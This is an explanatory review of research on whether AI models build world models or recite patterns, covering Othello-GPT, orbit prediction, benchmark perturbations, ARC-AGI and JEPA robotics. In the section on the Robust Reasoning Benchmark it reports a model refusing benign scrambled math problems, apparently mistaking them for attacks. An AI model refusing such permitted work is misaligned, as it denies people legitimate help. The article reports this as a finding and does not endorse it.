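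| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m1 × m2 / r² |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m1)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Here m1 and m2 are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Symbolic regression can recover Newton's law, and it did so from all five samples when Vafa and colleagues replaced the Transformer with a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

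Symbolic regression returns its best formula even if the numbers follow no simple rule, so the different formulas could come from bad predictions rather than from the model applying five separate laws. Either way, the model had not carried over anything like Newton's law from its training.

One objection is that the model's training gave it little reason to represent forces. The simulated planets didn't attract one another, so every orbit was an ellipse of the kind Kepler described. A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so that mass is nearly impossible to infer from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection. In the larger force experiment, they gave the model two true forces from every test system, which would help it account for the unknown masses. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass.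 The resulting formula, m1/e^r, does make the force weaken with distance, but it still isn't Newton's law.

They ran a smaller test on three general reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the other values without being told they were forces. Most results were poor, although the models had surely processed many explanations of Newton's law in training. The test covered only five solar systems and didn't include later models, but it shows that being able to state a law is different from recognizing an unlabeled case of it.

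### The inductive bias probe

The force experiment was one case of a more general test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to infer some kinds of rule and not others. If pretraining has given a model a representation of the underlying situation, that representation should be evident in what the model infers from a few new examples. The test examines these inferences rather than the network's activity, which an ordinary probe uses, and it doesn't depend on whether a researcher describes Othello discs as "black" or as "mine".

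One of their experiments uses a token that moves along a line with five positions. It starts at position 1, and R and L move it right and left. The sequences "R" and "R, R, L" both end at position 2. The test then works like this:

1. Give every position a label of 0 or 1 at random. Position 2 might get a 1.
2. Tune the pretrained model on 100 sequences with their labels.
3. Ask it to label new sequences.
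4. Repeat with other random labels, 100 times in all.
5. Check how often two sequences that end at the same position get the same label, and how often sequences that end at different positions get different ones.

A position that the examples didn't cover has no correct label, but a model that works from positions will always give "R" and "R, R, L", which end at the same position, the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the Transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for separating different ones. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks had predicted legal moves perfectly before the tuning.

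In Othello, the pretrained Transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, about the same as an untrained one. It often failed to separate different boards, especially if they allowed the same next moves, understandably, since such boards need the same next-token prediction. When Vafa and colleagues tuned a different network to draw the whole board, its drawings were often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves.

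Pretraining did help in another experiment, where Vafa and colleagues tuned networks to predict whether a board had more black or white discs. The pretrained Transformer reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one. So a network can contain information about the board that helps with new tasks, even if it doesn't organize its guesses by board when it has only a hundred arbitrary labels to learn from. The inductive bias probe tests what a model tends to learn next, while editing tests what it uses for its present task, so Othello-GPT can pass the editing test and a similar network can do poorly on the probe without contradiction.

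### Two positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the orbit model had failed and whether small changes would fix it. They made three changes, none of which gave the network information about gravity.

The first change was to stop cutting space into tokens. The earlier model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and the vectors for neighboring tokens started out unrelated. Liu and colleagues found that training had only partly arranged these vectors in order along a line, with an R² of 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, so imprecise positions make forces hard to calculate. In tests on simple waves, doubling the number of tokens made the gap between R² and a perfect score of 1 about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the training data shrank it by a factor of about 2.2. Extra data helped less at large scale, so they gave the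 network continuous coordinates instead.

With continuous coordinates, small errors built up from one predicted position to the next until the planet crashed into the sun or flew off into space. The second change was therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make sensible predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens.

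The third change limited how many past positions the network could use. Suppose a planet's coordinate along one axis is 10.0 and then 10.2. Without any force, the next value would be 10.4. If it is 10.3, the 0.1 difference comes from acceleration. A network that receives only the last two positions has to calculate that difference from where the planet is, which amounts to calculating the star's pull. With a hundred positions, it could instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

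Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both solutions:

| Past positions available | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | More accurate |

Both networks had learned something true and compact about orbits. The network that had learned Kepler's solution predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors than a force calculated from two. Training for accurate prediction therefore doesn't automatically favor the deeper law. Liu and colleagues got the force by limiting the network's input, which they did because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two successive positions. Someone studying an unexplained phenomenon would not have that hint. Earlier work had needed much stronger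 hints, though. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into their network.

The reply doesn't overturn all of the original result. Liu and colleagues used probes to read the force from the network, but they didn't edit it to see whether the predictions changed. They also didn't run Vafa's test, so we don't know whether the two-position network would learn to predict forces from a few examples. Their task was also easier in one respect, because every planet orbited a star of the same mass. If the mass varied, two positions would no longer determine the next one, and the network would need a third position or some other clue. Their work shows that an ordinary Transformer can represent a force when the setup requires it, but not that a general model would discover Newton's law in the kind of data Vafa and colleagues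 used.

### A world model or a collection of rules of thumb?

Some researchers think that a network learns a large collection of rules of thumb, each of which works in some cases, and produces answers by adding up their outputs, rather than by memorizing sequences or using a unified model. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in support of this view. In one, jylin04 and others describe Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics". In the other, Nikankin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about arithmetic in language models.

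For example, a network could add 274 and 358 by combining two rough rules, without storing the sum or carrying digits. One rule narrows the answer to between 627 and 636, and the other gives the last digit as 2, because 4 + 8 = 12. Only 632 satisfies both. A network with enough rules like these could answer nearly all sums correctly and still fail on a few for no obvious reason.

The editing experiments don't exclude this view. Othello-GPT clearly uses a representation of the board, but it might fill in each square, or pick legal moves, with hundreds of local rules instead of one general procedure. A network can have a world model, in the sense that it tracks states, and still update those states by rules of thumb. The sharper disagreement is over whether the representation is complete and whether it works outside familiar cases. Results on both questions differ between networks, as the table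 of taxi models shows.

Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk taxi model through training. It first learned to group intersections by which turns were legal and to track the goal's rough direction. It learned to distinguish individual intersections reliably only later. The groups largely survived in the finished model, so if it mistakes one intersection for another in the same group, its next turn is still legal.

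The network changed from sorting places by their legal turns to keeping a detailed map, while its training objective and data stayed the same. The share of intersections that the researchers could read rose along a smooth curve. This qualitative shift beyond surface statistics happened without a breakthrough in method, although in a tiny world where every street stays in place and the training data covered nearly all of it.

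Beckmann and colleagues compared that model with one of the same size that also had to predict its own next internal state. The extra objective raised the share of streets they could read correctly from 82% to 95%. Success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%, so the better map didn't bring a comparable improvement in driving.

### Inside large language models

Large language models are much harder to study, because researchers have no complete list of what they ought to represent. Behavioral tests can still expose inconsistencies. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Its consistency score was 0.21 out of 1. This score alone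 doesn't show that GPT-4 represents the puzzles badly, because, as the taxi model illustrates, a model can have a good representation and use it unreliably.

Researchers use circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, to look directly for the mechanism behind a model's output. The method breaks the model's activity into features, each of which responds to a recognizable concept or property, and graphs how they strengthen or suppress one another on the way to the output. The step from Dallas to Texas to Austin came from this kind of work. Another study applied the method to text with a fixed line width, where the model has to track how many characters are in the current line, a number the input doesn't state, and judge whether the next word will fit. These are examples of intermediate quantities that the model calculates itself, though each graph covers only one prompt or one narrow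 skill.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic went beyond single prompts, drawing on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialized processes that run outside awareness, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can use. The researchers looked for something with a similar function in Anthropic's Claude models.

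The researchers used a new tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it measures how much a small change in the activity at one layer would raise the chance that the model produces that word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to pick out what the model is generally ready to mention, rather than what it is about to write. In one example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it wrote the numbers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

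Gurnee and colleagues report that only a few of these representations are strongly active at a time, and that many parts of the network read from and write to them. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is evidence that the model uses the representations, not just that a probe can detect them.

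They also predicted that if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't. To test this, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they hadn't trained it on that behavior. When they removed the new representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

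These findings count against the claim that a language model works only by recalling which words tend to follow which. They are weaker evidence that it has a world model, because a workspace can hold a wrong concept as well as a correct one, and can pass along the output of a rule of thumb as easily as the output of a simulation. The suppression experiment suggests that the model can produce much of its fluent language and simple inference without the workspace but depends on it for harder reasoning.

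Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response. Their review is therefore more like an involved referee's than a replication. An article on Hugging Face's *J-Space* page reproduces a small example on an open model, showing that outsiders can apply the tool. Its author stresses that the results don't show whether the model has subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that either.

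The lens also has technical limits. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can show "force" but would miss an idea that takes several words to express, such as the law that connects force with distance.

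## How do tests separate understanding from memorised patterns?

Most researchers can't examine the internals of a commercial language model, but anyone can give it problems to solve. A correct answer may mean that the model worked out the problem, or that its training data contained the same problem with its solution. Researchers call it contamination when test questions leak into training data.

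New questions of the same kind prevent contamination but still allow shortcuts, such as BERT's reliance on the word "not". Chen and colleagues note that researchers therefore often build tests from cases unlike those in the training data. Success on such cases is called out-of-distribution generalization. They also cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. If developers train a model on thousands of problems that resemble a popular test, the model's score can rise without much change in the ability the test was meant to measure.

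### Changing the details

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school math problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 problems, and gave these tests to 25 models. The design assumes that anyone who understands a problem can solve it with a different name and different numbers of a similar size.

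They also added conditions to some problems. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. Adding a price cut to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the answer to $24, and then adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18.

Other problems include a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

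| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The results of changing names and numbers in the problems give this view little support, at least for the stronger models. The researchers also treat the variation in scores between sets of 100 problems as evidence, but luck could explain it. Gemma2-9b-it averaged 79.1%. If it had a 79.1% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100), or 4.1 points, which is more than the 3.0 points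 observed.

Ivanova and colleagues argued in a reply that several of the differences Mirzadeh and colleagues reported aren't statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions, but object that a solver who truly understands a problem should get it right every time. But people who understand subtraction sometimes make mistakes, and the paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues compares the models with an imagined grade-school student, not with real students.

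The effect of irrelevant remarks is far too large to be chance. Pupils might stumble over them too, since school problems rarely mention anything that doesn't matter. But the researchers also put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, in the prompt. Some models improved a lot, while others did no better. A person with eight worked copies of the kiwi problem would probably not subtract five in the ninth, so this is good evidence that the models that didn't improve did not reliably understand what the numbers stood for.

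Newer models handle distracting context better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 problems and reports that distracting context made only GPT-4o-mini collapse. The stronger models in that comparison, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025. The prompts differed from those in the earlier studies, so only the general pattern is comparable, not the exact scores.

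Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much stranger changes to problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition for high-school students. They kept the mathematics the same but rewrote the text in 13 ways, each of which a person could undo with pen and paper. In one version, every second line runs backwards. In another, "most" replaces "least" and a note explains that "most" means "least". The prompt explained how to decode the text wherever decoding was needed.

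GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two smaller models with openly available parameters lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat such text as an attempted attack. The scoring counts refusals as wrong answers, even though they don't show whether the model could do the mathematics.

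Reading the text can also be harder than solving the problem. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the lines ran alternately left and right, but 65% when the same text ran down one column and up the next. A language model receives text as tokens, and vertical text breaks the usual ones into single characters. Typing errors have a similar effect. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score in its "thinking" mode by an average of 14.7 percentage points, with the largest drop on school math problems. These failures matter to anyone who relies on the models, but they are weak evidence that a model can't reason about a problem it has read correctly.

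### Changing the rules

In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, where the number nine is written "10", 27 + 62 = 100. The units make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. You add in columns the same way, but carry at nine instead of ten.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes 11 tasks built on this principle. For example, models had to add in unusual bases, run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places. The assumption is that a solver with a general method will do about as well under the new rule, while one with memorized answers or a narrower method will do worse.

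A model might also fail because it ignored the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this with much easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did considerably worse on the altered tasks. In arithmetic, some models' scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

The best evidence of memorization is that models did arithmetic better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to the usual base 10. Difficulty does not easily explain this, since base 16 needs six extra digits. But the models were usually better than chance even under unfamiliar rules, and those that did well on the ordinary tasks tended to do well on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can reason and recite at the same time.

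People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people could adapt given enough time, but didn't test this. A drop in a model's score shows that its skill depends on familiar conditions, though people's skill might partly depend on them too.

The tasks that Wu and colleagues call "counterfactual" are interventions in Pearl's terms, as *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out, because the solver only has to set the base to 9 and calculate. A true counterfactual also requires using what actually happened to infer something hidden, as with the patient who took the pill. In the paper's school math tests, GPT-4o scored 93.1% on interventions and 68.6% on counterfactuals, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 95.1% and 82.2%, so success on changed rules doesn't guarantee success at this extra step.

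Models from 2026 still do worse when the facts are unfamiliar. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed facts in a database and asked the same questions as before. GPT-5.4-Mini's score did not drop when it only had to look up an entry, but it fell 10 points when the model had to combine tables and 19 points on the hardest questions. The model probably fell back on what it had learned in training. Some of the drop may also reflect an inflated score on the original database, where a model can sometimes answer correctly from memory without following the table.

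Programs allow a similar test because running them shows the right answer. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 predicted the behavior of programs with 99.12% accuracy but was significantly less robust to changes. It also reports that when changed inputs made programs crash, Gemini 3 Pro named the exact error in 49% of cases and GPT-5 Nano in 72%. Crashes may be rarer in the training data because programmers mostly publish code that works, but a system that traced each step of a program should also reach the step that fails.

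Open-ended questions are harder to score because many answers can be reasonable. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes a test in which models trace the long-range consequences of an imagined change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the six leading models tested, but were far from perfect. All six did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences.

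### Explaining a concept and using it

GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that they didn't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, fake settlements with impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

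Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding with questions on only a tiny part of a subject because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will reveal the mistake. They use the term "keystone" for a smallest set of questions that only a person with the right concept could answer correctly. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it may answer all the keystone questions correctly and still lack the concept.

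"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they could define. It covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models first defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then had to recognize examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, produce new ones and edit existing ones. They failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also answered about 27% of the yes-or-no recognition questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports this result as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.

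In another test, each model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether the example was valid. On the same scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for contradicting itself, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Mancoridis and colleagues think the models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. This explanation fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but had one of the two highest failure rates in editing.

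They also automated the search for contradictions. In one example, a model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, one on the father's side and the other on the mother's. It correctly answered that the two are third cousins, since the brothers' grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins. When the researchers asked the model to grade that answer, it marked it wrong.

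The overall rate in this automated test was 0.62, which corresponds to 31% of the model's judgments. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may approve its own wrong answers. The test could also overstate the rate, because the models wrote the questions and a badly worded question can have two defensible answers.

These failures are a strong reason not to infer understanding from a correct definition. They are weaker evidence that the models fail in ways no person would, because the paper gives examples of mistakes that people are unlikely to make but reports no human scores for the whole test. Some items involve judging whether an online forum post shows a particular bias, and people who can define the sunk cost fallacy may disagree about whether a post shows it. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these failure rates shouldn't be applied to the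 models of late 2026.

### Making a puzzle longer

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ - 1 moves. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, so a solver that knows and follows it should succeed with ten disks as well as with five.

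Apple researchers used this assumption in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and gradually increased the size. The models did well on small and medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size they solved almost none. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference.

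Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test measured something else. The models had to print every move, and the number of moves grows quickly:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Chance of no error if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

A model that has learned the procedure can therefore still fail, either because it reaches its output limit or because one slip spoils the whole list. Lawsen reported that models could write a correct program for 15 disks when he asked for one instead of the moves. He also pointed out that the test marked models wrong on some unsolvable versions of another puzzle, River Crossing. In that puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river, and no one can be left with someone else's partner unless their own is present. If the boat holds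 three people, six or more pairs can't all get across under this rule.

The replies don't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong within about five moves on a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles were rare in the training data. If so, the model's success with the better-known puzzle depended partly on familiarity.

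Newer evidence suggests that length itself is a problem. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated competition problems in one answer and scored only the last. All five open models, which had between 7 and 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. While they worked on it, some of their attention still went to the earlier problems. The leading commercial models were less affected. A mathematician may also tire after three problems, but can put the old notes away. Developers can similarly start a model afresh for each problem, or let it run the program for the Tower of Hanoi, but the test then measures the model together with its tools.

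### Learning a game without instructions

A more direct way to prevent memorization is to make every task new. François Chollet proposed ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape. The tasks rely on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the test is based on the assumption that a solver who can find a new rule from so few examples isn't recalling it.

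ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what each control does and what counts as winning.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
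|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, it writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. The ARC Prize Foundation published both of Astra's scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), so the difference between them isn't progress over time. One score comes from the Foundation's standard harness, which is neutral between AI companies. The other comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, which is the information it receives at each step.

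In a long game, a model can use an earlier discovery only if it is still in the model's context. Suppose the model learns on move 12 that blue tiles open doors. If the harness has dropped that observation by move 200, the model has to discover it again. Better notes can therefore raise the score without changing the model's parameters. The 99.9% score can still be correct, but it is a score for Astra with OpenAI's software, just as GeneGPT's was for a model with databases.

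OpenAI says Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation uses a score of 62.7% when comparing Astra with other models, and states that it isn't claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence. Even the lower figure is far above the 0.50% of six months earlier. Because the foundation keeps the games used for these scores private, the increase is strong evidence that such systems can do more than repeat solutions from their training data. It doesn't show that they could learn any new task equally well, because once a test is public, developers can make thousands of similar games for training, and a model can become good at that kind of game in particular.

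A correct grid also doesn't show how a model found it. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule as well as draw the answer for puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler set of grid puzzles built around concepts such as "inside" and "above". Given the grids as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did. For example, a model might identify the right shape by the number representing its color, although the puzzle was about its position.

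When the grids came as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, yet many of their stated rules still captured the intended idea. Accuracy alone therefore understated how well the models grasped the ideas with images and overstated it in the other format. The study is limited because a model's stated rule may differ from the process that produced its answer. It also tested models from 2025, so it can't show how Astra solves ARC-AGI-3.

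### Problems that nobody has solved

Mathematics can test how well AI manipulates ideas, because others can check a proof or an answer. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Each problem has a definite answer that its author already knows. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

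The two scores come from different versions of the test, the first with 50 problems and the one Astra took with 43. Epoch had revised the collection in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even problems written and reviewed by specialists can contain mistakes that make a capable model look worse than it is. But the errors are not nearly enough to explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

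A high score on Tier 4 shows that a system can find answers that experts consider very hard to reach. It is weaker evidence that the system can do research, because someone else has already chosen a question with an answer. Open problems are a stricter test. In the official run on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AI solved two, or about 3%. Solving two would be a contribution even for a person, because mathematicians had left all 68 unsolved.

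Success on an open problem also rules out the simplest kind of contamination, since the training data can't contain a solution that doesn't exist yet. The data can still contain most of the parts, such as a key lemma in a forgotten paper or a known method that nobody had applied to the problem. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so using these parts doesn't make the result a copy, but reviewers have to search the literature before they can judge how new an idea is.

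On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). They include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture (a famous problem in geometry) and a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

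A Lean proof is strong evidence because checking it doesn't require trusting OpenAI or the model. But the computer checks only the statement written in Lean. A mathematician still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the manuscript's claim, and that the result is new and worth having. By October 7, outside experts had had a day to do this for 722 manuscripts. We also can't calculate a success rate from the number of manuscripts without knowing how many problems the model tried. The Erdős run is more informative about this because the number of failures is known.

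A new proof that passes these checks is a successful manipulation of ideas, whatever process produced it. Even if we define understanding by ability, before saying the system understands the proof we would also want to know whether it can adapt the method to a related problem and recognize where the method would fail.

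## Would learning from the physical world supply what is missing?

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who received the 2018 Turing Award, argues that text is too limited a source for intelligence and that machines must learn how the world responds to action. He left Meta in December 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company that, according to The Sociable, raised $1.03 billion to pursue this idea. Google DeepMind and World Labs also build what they call world models, though by different methods.

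### LeCun's case against language models

According to LeCun, an agent has to predict what its action will do before it acts, and it can learn to do this by observing the world. A language model learns only from descriptions. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of the field, illustrates this concern with a glass that someone knocks off a table. Asked what happens next, a chatbot explains potential energy and stress waves, while a child of five or six just says that the glass breaks.

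In slides from April 2026, LeCun (2026) separates two ways of building an agent. One maps each situation directly to an action, while the other predicts the results of possible actions and searches for a sequence that accomplishes the task. He puts agents based on language models in the first group and claims that they cannot imagine the effects of their actions. A robot of the first kind might close its gripper because human operators usually did so when a glass was in front of them. A robot of the second kind might predict that closing the gripper at that spot would tip the glass over, and try another spot.

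LeCun also objects to predicting every detail. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) says that generative models have been astonishingly successful with language but work poorly on sensor data, much of which is unpredictable. Suppose the wind is equally likely to make a patch of grass bright (1) or dark (0) in the next video frame. Under a squared-error loss, the best forecast is 0.5, a gray that never occurs, and no amount of training can bring the average loss below 0.25. In the total loss, thousands of such patches can outweigh the small region where a glass is sliding towards the edge of a table. Many video generators avoid the gray by producing one sharp possibility at random, but they still have to generate the unpredictable detail in the grass.

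Someone could accept one of these complaints and reject the others. A developer could make a language model predict the results of several actions before choosing one, while a robot trained on video could map images directly to movements without predicting their results.

### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The most complete public example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

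1. Hide parts of a video clip. A network called an encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, their encoding.
2. Let a second encoder turn the complete clip into numbers.
3. Train a third network, the predictor, to work out the second encoder's numbers for the hidden parts. The loss is the distance between the predicted numbers and the real ones, and no step reconstructs pixels.
4. Freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on recordings of a robot. It receives the current encoding, the position of the robot's arm and a movement, and it predicts the encoding of the next frame.
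5. To plan, encode a picture of the goal. Sample many possible movements, predict the result of each, and keep the ones whose predicted results are closest to the goal. Sample again around those, and repeat several times.
6. Carry out the first movement, take a new picture and plan again.

If each encoding were a single number, the robot might start at 4 with its goal at 10. If the predictor calculates that three possible movements would lead to 3, 6 and 9, the distances from the goal are 7, 4 and 1, so the robot makes the third movement. The robot needs no reward and no training for the particular task.

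Steps 2 and 3 have a trivial solution in which both encoders give every clip the same numbers, say (0, 0, 0). The predictor would then always be right, but the encodings would contain no information. Pixel prediction avoids this problem because the video itself fixes the target. In V-JEPA 2, the second encoder is a slowly updated average of the first one's past versions, and training never adjusts it directly to make the predictor's task easier. Newer models add a penalty that is low only when the encodings spread out evenly in all directions, so identical encodings receive a heavy penalty.

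### V-JEPA 2 in two unfamiliar labs

Meta trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. The robot recordings totaled less than 62 hours and came from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. Assran and colleagues then tested the system on the same type of arm in two labs that were not in the recordings, without collecting any new data there. They compared it with Octo, a model that maps images directly to movements. Octo had already learned from over a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on all of Droid.

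| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure averages ten trials in each lab. With so few trials, the 80% for the cup is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The box results are also odd, because the robot failed more often when it only had to grasp the box than when it had to grasp it and then place it. The two tasks must have differed in some other way that made grasping easier in the pick-and-place task.

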